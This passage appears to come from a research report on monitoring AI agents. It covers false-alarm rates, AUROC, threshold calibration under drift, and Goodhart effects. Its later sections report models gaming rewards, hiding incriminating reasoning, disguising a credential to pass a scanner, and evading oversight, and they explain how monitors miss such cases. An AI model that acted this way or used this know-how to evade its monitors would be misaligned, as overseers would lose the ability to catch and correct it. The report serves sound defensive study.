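These figures measure how well the rules sort alerts that a bank's systems have already raised, not how well they pick suspicious customers out of all customers. The data are also synthetic. Jensen and colleagues say that 95% to 98% of alerts in real banks can be false.

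Comparing the detectors in this section shows how misleading precision can be on its own. The likelihood ratios are calculated from the reported rates.

| Detector | Share of cases that are bad | Precision | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Invented monitor of 10 million trajectories | 0.0001% | 0.09% | 900 |
| Detector of failed agent runs | 87% | 98% | about 6 |
| Detector of hijacked agents | 2% | 7.6% | about 4 |
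| Money-laundering rules | 17% (assumed) | 18% | about 1.07 |

The monitor with the lowest precision has by far the most informative flags. The money-laundering rules have 200 times its precision, but an investigator learns almost nothing from their flags.

### Why a high AUROC can mislead

Researchers often summarize a monitor's performance with a single number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to loose. It starts where the monitor flags nothing and ends where it flags everything, and a monitor that flags at random produces a straight line between those points. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad trajectory gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

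AUROC gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%, but a developer with 10 million trajectories can tolerate only the very lowest rates. Rates below 0.1% make up one-thousandth of that range and contribute at most 0.001 to the total, so AUROC barely reflects how much a monitor catches at those rates.

Suppose two hypothetical monitors score the 10 million trajectories. Monitor A gives 1% of the harmless trajectories higher scores than any bad one, and ranks all the bad ones above the remaining 99%. Its AUROC is 0.99, but a reviewer who starts with the highest scores will read about 100,000 harmless trajectories before reaching a bad one. Monitor B ranks half of the bad trajectories above everything else and gives the other half random scores. Its AUROC is 0.75, but the first five trajectories the reviewer opens are all bad.

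Real detectors can behave like monitor A. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce something it would normally refuse. They tried four detectors that read a model's internal signals, using four small open models and twelve families of attack. Against one family, a detector on Llama 3 had an AUROC of 0.918 but caught only 0.2% of the attacks at a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives. The attacks scored above most harmless prompts but just below the threshold. On Llama 2, the same detector caught 11% of that family's attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%.

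At a stricter false-positive limit of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 42% of attacks on average across the twelve families, although average AUROC was as high as 0.962. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting recall for each family of attack at a fixed low false-positive rate, with AUROC as a supplement. The models they tested are small and some are several years old, so the exact figures probably don't apply to the monitors that AI companies use on their own agents. The attacks were also published ones that nobody had adapted to the detectors, so the results, if anything, overstate how well the detectors work.

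Even a 1% limit on false alarms is loose when the events are rare. Across 10 million trajectories, it allows 100,000 false alarms, about 11,000 times the 9 at which half the flags would be correct. Testing a monitor at 1% doesn't show how it performs at the lower rate a developer can tolerate.

Some monitors cannot reach that rate at any useful threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that a monitor's possible scores limit its possible thresholds. If a monitor grades trajectories from 0 to 10 and gives one harmless trajectory in 1,000 a 10, even its strictest useful threshold flags 0.1% of harmless traffic. The developer would need finer scores or a second check on every trajectory that gets a 10.

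### When a miss costs far more than a false alarm

A developer could reply that low precision is acceptable. If a missed case means someone steals the company's model weights and a false alarm means a few minutes of reading, thousands of false alarms for each true one might be worth tolerating.

The reply is often right, and it is possible to say when. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose whichever decision has the lowest expected cost. Let *p* be the probability that a trajectory is bad, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, counting only the harm that a flag would have prevented. For simplicity, suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Leaving the trajectory alone then has an expected cost of *pM*, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*,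 which rearranges to:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false alarm costs $50 of a reviewer's time and a miss costs $1 million, a flag is worth reviewing when its chance of being right is above about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. In the worked case, the average is well above that, at about one in 1,100. The 10,000 false alarms cost $500,000 and the 9 catches save $9 million. Reviewing the flags is worthwhile as long as a miss costs more than about $56,000. A developer that required 50% precision here would discard useful flags.

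Very low precision made sense in the scan that Anthropic ran after its fourth incident. The first stage sent millions of transcripts to the second, although the four known incidents involved only seven runs. But Claude did the second-stage reading, so each false alarm used a little computing time and no human attention.

If a flag has a likelihood ratio of 1, it carries no information, and the chance that a flagged trajectory is bad equals the base rate. That rate is either high enough to justify reviewing every trajectory or too low to justify reviewing any, so the developer could ignore the flag in both cases. The prospect of great harm from a missed bad trajectory is a good reason to review more activity, but not a reason to choose the flagged part of it. With a ratio of 1.07, the money-laundering rules would change the best decision only where the reasons for and against reviewing were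 already very close to balanced.

The reply also assumes that a false alarm still costs $50 as the flags pile up, and this is where it most often fails. Suppose the reviewers can read 1,000 flags and the monitor raises about 10,000. If they choose at random, they will see on average 0.9 of the 9 true flags. Each extra false alarm then costs more than the time it takes to read, because it may take the place of a true one. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* treats review capacity as what sets the threshold in practice. If reviewers can read 1,000 flags from 10 million trajectories, the monitor can flag at most 0.01% of them, and the best monitor catches the most bad cases at that rate.

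False alarms from a blocking monitor are expensive from the start because they interrupt work. If each one wastes $2,000 of an agent's and an engineer's time, the 10,000 false alarms cost $20 million, which outweighs the $9 million the monitor saves. Anthropic's decision to leave its cyber classifiers out of cyber evaluations is easy to defend on these grounds. The classifiers would have stopped most of the evaluations, and if they had only raised flags for later review, reviewers would have learned very little from them. The evaluations needed a monitor that checked whether the model was leaving the test network.

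A miss can also cost less than it appears to. If an offline monitor flags the theft of model weights after they are gone, the flag helps only with harm the company can still prevent. If reviewers recognise only one in twenty true flags, the 9 true flags save about $450,000 on average instead of $9 million, less than the $500,000 cost of the false alarms.

Finally, the formula requires a probability the developer can trust. A threshold of one in 20,000 works only if the monitor can distinguish a trajectory with a one in 20,000 chance of being bad from one with a one in 200,000 chance, and a score from 0 to 10 is unlikely to be that precise. Checking the probability would mean reviewing tens of thousands of trajectories with scores near the threshold to find a few bad ones. In practice, developers tend to set the threshold by the rate of false alarms on a sample of harmless activity. That rate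 is much easier to measure, but it holds only while the activity stays similar to the sample.

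## Thresholds that stop fitting when conditions change

To set a threshold by its false-alarm rate, a developer first chooses a false-positive budget, such as 1% of harmless trajectories. The developer then runs the monitor on a calibration set, a sample of trajectories it believes are harmless, and sorts the scores from highest to lowest. With 999 calibration trajectories and a 1% budget, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, and the monitor flags any trajectory that scores above it.

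If a new harmless trajectory comes from the same source as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to have any rank among their 1,000 combined scores. It therefore has a 1% chance of being in the top ten, and so above the threshold. This holds however the monitor works and whatever its scores mean, as long as the new trajectory and the calibration ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of their scores is equally likely. If harmless trajectories start to score higher, more than 1% of them will cross the threshold.

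The false-positive budget is only approximate even when nothing changes, because a calibration set may happen to contain unusually low scores. With a 5% budget and 200 calibration prompts, chance can explain false-positive rates of up to about 9%, according to Tehabsim and colleagues. Strict budgets also need large samples. With *n* harmless calibration trajectories, the ranking argument supports false-positive rates no lower than 1/(*n* + 1), so a rate of 0.001% requires 99,999 trajectories.

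### Different inputs

A monitor may receive inputs unlike those in its calibration set, such as much longer ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One probe, trained on short prompts, takes a weighted average over the whole text. It missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of long ones. The long prompts combined a harmful request with a large amount of ordinary code, which probably diluted the signal.

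Another probe uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average. It missed none of the long attacks, but it flagged 82% of harmless coding prompts that the researchers had extended with code to more than 900,000 tokens on average, compared with 1.1% of short harmless prompts. This is probably because a longer text has more tokens that could score highly by chance. Agent runs also vary greatly in length, so a monitor tuned on short runs could miss attacks or flag harmless behavior in long ones.

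Agents also acquire new tools. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* simulates this by hiding tool names from detectors that had learned to use those names. With every name hidden, one detector's false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. The rate for another detector, which reads the sequence of tool calls, rose from 4.5% to 74%. Neither detector's training data included unknown tools, so training had never corrected the effect of missing names on their scores. When the researchers hid some names at random during training, the second detector's false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

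A change in conditions can make a threshold wrong without making the monitor worse at ranking trajectories. If every score rises by the same amount, the monitor's ranking and AUROC stay the same, but more harmless trajectories exceed the old threshold. *SpecGuard* (2026) reports something close to this for a detector of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The detector measures how often a model agrees with predictions of its next tokens. Agreement is normally high on structured tasks and lower on open-ended summaries, so a threshold that suits one is wrong for the other. Triggered outputs still had much lower average agreement than clean outputs in all four kinds of task.

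### A different base rate

If only the base rate of bad trajectories changes, the score distributions for bad and harmless trajectories stay the same. Recall and the false-positive rate therefore don't change, and the threshold still meets its false-positive budget. Precision does change, as does the fraction of trajectories that are bad at any given probability the monitor outputs.

Suppose a developer tunes a monitor for coding agents on a test set in which half the runs are bad, and its probabilities are accurate there. In live use, one run in 10,000 is bad. The monitor gives a live run a score of 0.9, which on the test set meant odds of 9 to 1. To correct the odds, the developer multiplies them by the change in the base-rate odds:

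corrected odds = stated odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

The old base-rate odds were 1 to 1 and the new ones are 1 to 9,999. The corrected odds are 9 to 9,999, a probability of 9/10,008, or about 0.09%. The table gives the same correction for other scores and base rates.

| Score from a monitor tuned on half bad cases | Base rate 1% | Base rate 1 in 10,000 | Base rate 1 in a million |
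|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.09% | 0.0009% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 9% | 0.1% |

The correction also changes the best threshold. In the earlier example, a false alarm cost $50 and a miss cost $1 million, so a flag was worth reviewing if its chance of being right was above one in 20,000. At a base rate of one in 10,000, that chance corresponds to an uncorrected score of about 0.33. If the base rate fell to one in a million, it would correspond to an uncorrected score of about 0.98.

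The correction doesn't require retraining, but the developer has to know the live base rate and usually has only a rough estimate. If bad runs are ten times as common as the developer assumes, the small probabilities in the table are about ten times too low. The correction also accounts only for a change in the proportions of good and bad runs, so it gives the wrong answer if live bad runs look different from the ones in the test set.

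### A changed meaning

The same behaviour can be acceptable in one situation and a sign of trouble in another. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) used language models as judges on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office work and encounter instructions planted to hijack them. The judges looked at the tool calls an agent was about to make and estimated whether it was following a planted instruction. They raised more false alarms on tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging service, than on banking tasks.

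Jia and colleagues don't quantify the difference, but they trace its causes. Some of the Slack agents read every channel, which their user's task required but was also the first step of the planted attack. Others forwarded an article to a channel, as asked, along with the malicious text inside it. Jia and colleagues' labels don't count this as obeying the planted instruction, although it spreads the instruction to new readers. A threshold that works for banking may therefore be too loose for Slack, and part of the disagreement is about what should count as bad.

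The meaning of a command can also change over time within one workplace. If a company decides on Monday that its agents may restart production servers, a restart command that deserved a flag the previous Friday is now routine. The log line is identical, so the monitor can't detect the change from its input.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) shows formally that two identical transcripts can call for different decisions under different policies, so no monitor that sees only the transcript can be right in both cases. Changing the threshold does not solve this, because the monitor still cannot see which policy applies.

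### A new version of the monitored model

A new model version can bring all of these changes at once. It may write longer reasoning and use unfamiliar tools, misbehave more or less often than the old version, and have permission to do things the old version had to ask about.

Xiao's experiment illustrates much of this. Two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, acted as email agents under a guardrail called DonkeyRail, which compares the wording of each reply with the records the agent has retrieved. DonkeyRail flags replies that overlap heavily with those records, because a planted instruction can spread when one agent copies it into a message that another agent reads. In the attacks, the planted instruction asked for a harmless extra sum so that Xiao could check whether later agents obeyed it.

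For each model, Xiao set a threshold so that fewer than 2% of 192 legitimate replies would cross it, and none did. On another 192 legitimate replies per model, this time to differently worded requests, the thresholds flagged 7.8% of Luna's and 35.9% of Sol's. The stricter calibration also reduced detection. Of the 19 Luna replies that passed on a working instruction, the guardrail caught 11 at its default threshold and one at the calibrated threshold.

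Sol's replies probably triggered more flags partly because Sol was better at reproducing text when users asked for it. When a user asked for a template to be reused in full, Sol did so in 46 of 48 cases and Luna in 8. At the default threshold, DonkeyRail flagged all 123 replies in which either model correctly reproduced a text the user had asked for.

The base rate also differed. Luna passed on a working instruction in 19 of 72 attacks and Sol in none. A developer that replaced Luna with Sol would have received more false alarms, even though there were no working instructions left for the monitor to detect. The experiment used one synthetic email task, and the two models ran with different reasoning settings, so the size of the change may not apply elsewhere.

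### From curated prompts to real users

In a jailbreak study published in November 2026, Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether detectors stay within their false-positive budget on real traffic. They used 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, to set thresholds with a false-positive budget of 5%. They did this for each of their four internal detectors on four open models, and for a fifth detector that looks only for unusual text. They then measured false positives on harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of messages that real people sent to chatbots.

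One of the internal detectors, MTK, compares a prompt's internal representation with those of known harmless and malicious prompts. With the Dolly threshold, it flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the budget.

For MTK and a simple probe, the Dolly threshold produced more false positives partly because Dolly had also supplied some of the harmless examples the detectors learned from. Other Dolly prompts then received unusually low scores, which put the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. The size of the calibration set does not explain the false positives, because Tehabsim and colleagues found a lower rate when they calibrated MTK on an equally small sample of ToxicChat. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak also made little difference.

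Recalibrating on ToxicChat brought false positives back to around 5%, but detection fell sharply in most cases. The table shows some of the results, with detection averaged over the twelve attack families.

| Detector and model | False positives, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | False positives, ToxicChat threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
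| MTK, Llama-2 | 23.6% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| MTK, Llama-3 | 11.6% | 93.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |
| Simple probe, Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| Simple probe, Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 2.8% | 50.6% |
| HiddenDetect, Mistral | 2.6% | 3.7% | 7.2% | 9.4% |

Before recalibration, MTK on Llama-2 caught nearly every attack because it flagged almost a quarter of everything. Recalibration made its flags more informative, raising their likelihood ratio from 4 to about 11, but it then missed 43% of the attacks. For HiddenDetect on Mistral, the Dolly threshold had been too high because real prompts scored lower than curated ones, so recalibration lowered it.

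With a 1% budget on real prompts, MTK caught between 12.5% and 36.9% of attacks. Tests on curated prompts can therefore be very misleading. A developer that expected 95% detection at a 5% false-positive rate could achieve either on real traffic, but not both.

### How many labels it takes to notice

The developer in that example would at least see the extra false alarms, but a rise in missed cases is harder to notice. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measured how many labelled examples it takes to notice such a rise in a related task, where three small language models judge whether short factual claims are true without looking anything up. The panel accepting a false claim is similar to a monitor missing a bad trajectory.

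Judges on a panel often share blind spots, so they can agree and still be wrong. JuryProbe tests the panel on claims known to be false. If the judges make the same mistakes much more often than independent judges would, it has every claim they accept checked against a trusted reference. Otherwise it keeps their verdicts.

In the stress test, the panel first passed an audit on self-contradictory false claims, accepting only 1.3% of them. Zhou and Lin then replaced a growing share of those claims with ones that had wrong numbers, had wrong names or contradicted scientific evidence. They ran new audits with 25, 50 or 95 false claims on ten random splits of the data. The last three columns show how many of the ten audits revealed the problem.

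| New false claims | Share replaced | False claims the panel accepted | 25 labels | 50 labels | 95 labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong numbers | 10% | 5.4% | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Wrong numbers | 50% | 21.7% | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong numbers | 100% | 42.9% | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong names | 10% | 2.1% | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong names | 50% | 6.3% | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong names | 100% | 11.1% | 3 | 6 | 10 |
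| Scientific claims | 10% | 3.3% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Scientific claims | 50% | 11.3% | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Scientific claims | 100% | 19.8% | 4 | 6 | 10 |

When all the claims had changed, audits of 25 claims detected the problem in half of the 30 splits, and audits of 95 detected it in all of them. When only a tenth had changed, even the largest audits detected it in 16 of 30. No audit raised a false alarm when nothing had changed.

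An audit that only counts the panel's errors might detect large changes with fewer labels. JuryProbe's audit needs more data because it also has to establish that the judges err together. If the panel's true error rate has risen from 1.3% to 43%, a sample of 25 false claims will almost certainly contain at least three errors, which would happen less than 1% of the time at the old rate. Counting would help less with the wrong names, where the error rate is 11% and a sample of 25 false claims would contain at least three errors only about half the time.

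### What each remedy needs

The available remedies differ mainly in the labels they need and in what they assume about future data.

| Remedy | Labels | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrating false positives on recent traffic | None, if nearly all of it is harmless | Future traffic resembles the recent sample |
| Drift alarm on inputs or scores | None | A harmful change is visible in them |
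| Drift alarm on errors | A continuing supply of human labels | The labelled cases represent the traffic |
| Conformal threshold | A harmless calibration set | Calibration and live data are exchangeable |
| Threshold for each setting | A harmless calibration set per setting | Each setting stays stable |
| Recalibrating recall | Bad cases of every important kind | Future bad cases resemble them |

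A detector's false-positive rate is easy to recalibrate because recent traffic is plentiful and mostly harmless. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* tests this on detectors moved to unfamiliar work, such as from email and coding to medicine. With the old threshold, one detector's false-positive rate rose from 19% to between 50% and 72%. The researchers then used 200 unlabelled runs from the new setting to choose a threshold that restored the original number of alerts, which lowered the rate to between 22% and 31%.

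The sequence-reading detector did much worse. If 2% of runs were attacks, its recall under the same procedure would have been 12% to 27%, compared with 68% in the original setting. The procedure fixes the number of alerts regardless of which ones are correct, so if attacks became more common, it would raise the threshold to remove the extra alerts.

A drift alarm is meant to signal when the developer should recalibrate. The simplest kind compares the latest inputs or scores with older ones and needs no labels. It would probably detect longer runs or new tools, but not a new company policy that leaves the logs unchanged. It would also have trouble detecting a rise in bad runs from one to ten in 10,000, because this changes only 0.09% of the traffic.

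Another kind of alarm tracks errors directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of human labels with many labels from another model. In a test on a question-answering model, this method raised the alarm considerably sooner when conditions changed, and its false-alarm rate stayed below the 15% target when they did not. Wrong answers are common enough that a small set of human labels will include some. But a similarly small random sample of agent runs would usually contain no serious misbehaviour, so the alarm would depend on the other model's labels.

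Conformal methods turn the ranking argument from the start of this section into a formal guarantee about error rates. They work with any monitor, but the guarantee holds only while the data remain exchangeable. *ConfGuard* (2026) applies them to predictive maintenance, where language-model agents help decide when machines need repair. Its monitor is supposed to escalate no more than 5% of the time windows from a healthy machine. In simulated fleets, the average escalation rate was between 2.1% and 3.4% when the calibration machines and the live ones came from the same source. When the researchers calibrated on machines that ran smoothly and tested on machines that switched between operating conditions, the average was 4.0%, but one of ten repetitions reached 6.1%. Even a much larger excess would not have contradicted the guarantee, because it does not cover data from a different source.

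Separate thresholds help when the settings differ but each one is fairly stable. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, one detector still ranked runs well in new kinds of work, with an AUROC of at least 0.90. But at its old threshold, false positives rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in medical, coding and web tasks. Recall fell to 35% in banking and 62% in email, so no single threshold would have suited all five.

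The false alarm rate also varied for a monitor built on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had no training on the benchmarks. It flagged 3.8% of harmless runs in AgentDojo but 31.3% of runs without a successful attack in AgentDrift, where about a quarter of those runs were deliberately difficult. If 2% of runs were attacks, about 32% of its flags would be correct in AgentDojo and about 5% in AgentDrift.

But this method needs a separate calibration set for each setting. A developer with 50 harmless runs from a new setting cannot use the ranking argument to promise a false-positive rate below about 2%. The developer could borrow data from similar settings, but would then have to assume that those settings produce similar scores.

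Changing the monitor can make recalibration less urgent. When Kramár and colleagues included long prompts in training, their averaging probe missed 1.3% of long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much. A redesigned probe that scores short stretches of text missed 3.0% and needed only short training prompts. Both probes flagged about 1.2% of long harmless prompts. However, the researchers could prepare for long prompts because they already knew these were a problem.

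### Why recall is harder to restore

A company with thousands of agents may collect enough harmless cases in a few hours to recalibrate its false positive rate. Recalibrating recall requires bad cases, and a developer needs about 60 of them to estimate a recall of about 80% to within ten percentage points. If one in 10,000 trajectories is bad, the developer would have to label about 600,000 randomly chosen trajectories to find 60 bad ones. Zhou and Lin's largest audits used 95 cases already known to be false. Finding 95 bad trajectories at the same rate would require labelling about 950,000.

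Confirmed flags are much easier to collect, but they leave out the cases the monitor missed. Old incidents may come from a model the company no longer uses. Synthetic attack transcripts are another source, but they may differ from real cases.

This difference in evidence tends to push thresholds up. When false alarms increase, reviewers complain and the developer raises the threshold. Nobody has an obvious reason to lower it when recall falls, because reviewers only see fewer flags, as they would have in the banking tasks where one detector's recall fell to 35%.

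Changing a monitor to catch more of one kind of bad behaviour can make it worse at catching others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with examples that resembled a family of attacks it often missed, then reset the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of the targeted family fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and average detection of the other eleven fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. The thresholds for the original and modified prompt sets were set for the same false-positive rate, so a developer that checked only false alarms would have had no reason to prefer either set.

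## When the monitored system shapes the signal

New tools, longer inputs and different users change a monitor's flags by accident. The flags can also change because the monitored system or its developer responds to the monitoring. The system writes the reasoning and commands that a text monitor reads, and computes the activations that a probe reads. The developer decides what to log and what counts as a flag. If either benefits from fewer flags, the flags can become rarer while the system's behaviour stays the same.

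The agent that used a colleague's password might know that a monitor will read its record and write the record to look innocent, which is deliberate gaming. It might instead have no such plan, but come from a training process that gave less reward to versions that wrote openly about borrowed passwords, which is selection by training. Or it might wrongly believe that the engineer gave it the password, and the monitor might accept this honest error as fact.

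The three records could contain the same sentence, so the monitor may be unable to distinguish deliberate gaming, selection and honest error, even though they need different remedies. To guard against deliberate gaming, a developer needs evidence from a source the agent cannot write to, such as a network log. Selection is a reason to change the training. An honest error does not harm monitoring if the monitor checks the agent's claims before accepting them.

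### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control, an observation now known as Goodhart's law. The link between flags and misbehaviour is one such regularity. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways such a link can fail.

In the regressional variant, someone who selects for a low flag count also selects for everything else that lowers the count, including luck. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model that all misbehave equally often and would each average 10 flags in a test. The version with the fewest flags will typically have about five, so it will look twice as safe as the average version even though it is no safer.

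The extremal variant occurs when a link that holds over the usual range fails at its edge. Among ordinary versions of a model, fewer flags may well mean better behaviour. But a version with no flags in a million runs is far outside the range anyone has checked, and its reasoning might be so short that the monitor has little to judge.

The causal variant occurs when people act on a sign of something without changing its cause. Honest models may tend to admit the limits of their work, so a developer might reward such admissions. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview kept earning a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers to its answers. It had also begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments, or practice tasks, that had taught the model to do this.

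The adversarial variant requires another party that has its own goal and responds to the measure. For example, an OpenAI model disguised a login credential to get it past a scanner.

### Why penalising flags can backfire

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. If a monitor catches the model cheating during training, an obvious response is to lower the score of every attempt the monitor flags, but this can go wrong, as in the following invented example.

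Suppose a flaw in an environment lets a model earn a reward of 1 by cheating, while honest work earns 0.4 on average. At the start, 80% of runs are honest. In 18% the model cheats and says so in its reasoning, and in 2% it cheats without saying so. The monitor flags 90% of the runs in which the model admits cheating, 10% of those in which it cheats silently, and no honest runs. The developer subtracts 0.8 from the reward for each flagged run.

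Open cheating now earns 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28 on average, which is less than honest work, so the penalty discourages it as intended. Silent cheating earns 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92, more than twice as much as honest work. Each round of training in the table multiplies the share of each kind of run by e^(5 × average reward), then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| | Honest | Cheats openly | Cheats silently | Runs flagged | Share of cheating that the monitor flags |
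|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 80% | 18% | 2% | 16.4% | 82% |
| After one round | 68% | 8% | 23% | 9.9% | 31% |
| After two rounds | 18% | 1% | 81% | 9.2% | 11% |

Flags fall by almost half while cheating rises from 20% of runs to 82%. This can happen without the model knowing that the monitor exists, as long as a few of its first attempts cheat without raising a flag and training reinforces them.

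A penalty makes cheating less attractive than honest work when the penalty multiplied by the chance of a flag exceeds what the model gains by cheating. Here the gain is 0.6, so to deter all cheating the monitor would have to flag more than 75% of the cases of each kind. The penalty suppresses the kinds that the monitor catches this often and leaves the others profitable.

In 2025, OpenAI published evidence that if a model's reward depends on how its chain of thought looks, the model can learn to leave out incriminating thoughts and misbehave anyway. In a May 2026 post, OpenAI gave this as the reason for its policy against grading the reasoning during reinforcement learning. The post also disclosed breaches of the policy. A new automated check had found that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking.

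Anthropic had made the same mistake. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), written before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for seemingly preventing it. A developer can evidently break its own rule in several released models without anyone inside or outside the company knowing.

OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability (how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from what it reads), but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI let Redwood Research see a draft, and Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) examines the evidence. The graders' access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and OpenAI's monitorability score stayed about the same over the affected training. The reviewer concluded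 that these results removed about 80% of the added concern about deploying the models.

The rest of the concern is that training may have suppressed rare statements. The graders scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories. Suppose that the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of those, and that the grader lowered the score only when it did. The penalty would affect about 15 trajectories in a million (the review gives 150, apparently an arithmetic slip). The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the graders' average scores and the monitorability score hardly moved. Redwood puts the chance that training suppressed something like this at around 3%.

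It is unknown how much pressure it takes to teach a model such an omission. In OpenAI's experiments, grading the reasoning did not change the properties tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. All but one of the experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models had. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties but points out that others may change faster. Anthropic's mistake was larger by one measure. According to Redwood, Anthropic's training exposed the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

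Keeping graders from seeing the reasoning removes the most direct pressure on it, but the reasoning can still become misleading. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two training runs that differed in one common technical setting. Both models learned to cheat on coding tasks despite instructions not to. One described its cheating in its reasoning, while the other's reasoning did not match what it did. The work is preliminary, and two runs are too few to show that the setting caused the difference. According to Redwood, a model trained on an earlier model's outputs may also pick up that model's habit of leaving things out, and training that rewards clean-looking answers can affect the reasoning too.

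Anthropic faced this problem in August 2026, when it wanted real-time monitoring of its training environments. For evaluations, it had built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic modified the classifier for training to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Ending a task during training deprives the model of any reward it would have earned, so even a monitor meant only for protection acts as a penalty. Leaving flagged runs out of training would not fully remove the incentive, because cheating that the monitor missed would still be rewarded and become more common.

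The more reliable remedy is to stop rewarding the cheating. If someone fixes the flawed environment in the example so that cheating earns nothing, honest work earns more reward whether or not the monitor detects cheating. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April, flagged over 10% of them for flaws that included rewarding cheating, and reinstated those only after fixing them. The monitor's flags went to people who could fix the environments and did not affect the model's score.

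Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose adding a stage of training that makes the reasoning more useful to a monitor. They reward reasoning *C* for being informative about the model's output *Y*. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(*C*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *C*)

H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output *Y* before anyone reads the reasoning *C*, and H(*Y* | *C*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model has none to adapt to. Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor because of earlier training, which in one case was training against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. But reasoning can predict a model's actions very well and still be wrong about whether those actions are acceptable.

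### Whether models can disguise their reasoning on purpose

Unlike selection by training, deliberate gaming requires intention and a model that can control what it writes while it reasons. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were bad at this kind of control. The tests instruct a model to reason in a certain way, such as working through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 36.1% across more than 13 models, and most were below 10%. The same models obeyed similar instructions about their final answers 38% to 69% of the time. Telling a model that it was being monitored raised its control over its reasoning by at most four percentage points.

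These results are reassuring about a model that disguises its reasoning on the spot, but they are less relevant to one that has already learned in training to leave certain things out, since it has no instruction to follow and nothing to suppress.

The outlook also got worse during 2026. In the March study, a common form of reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their reasoning by more than a factor of ten. An earlier OpenAI study had found that reinforcement learning at the largest scales then in use did not seem to do much damage to monitorability. But by November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase control. It also found that stronger base models and some architecture changes let models do more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI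 calls both measures imperfect but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

One released model already fits this forecast. The Next Web (TNW, 2026) reported that when GPT-6 Astra tried to evade oversight, its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), the company now measures monitorability during training as well as before deployment. This gives OpenAI a chance to notice a decline before it releases a model.

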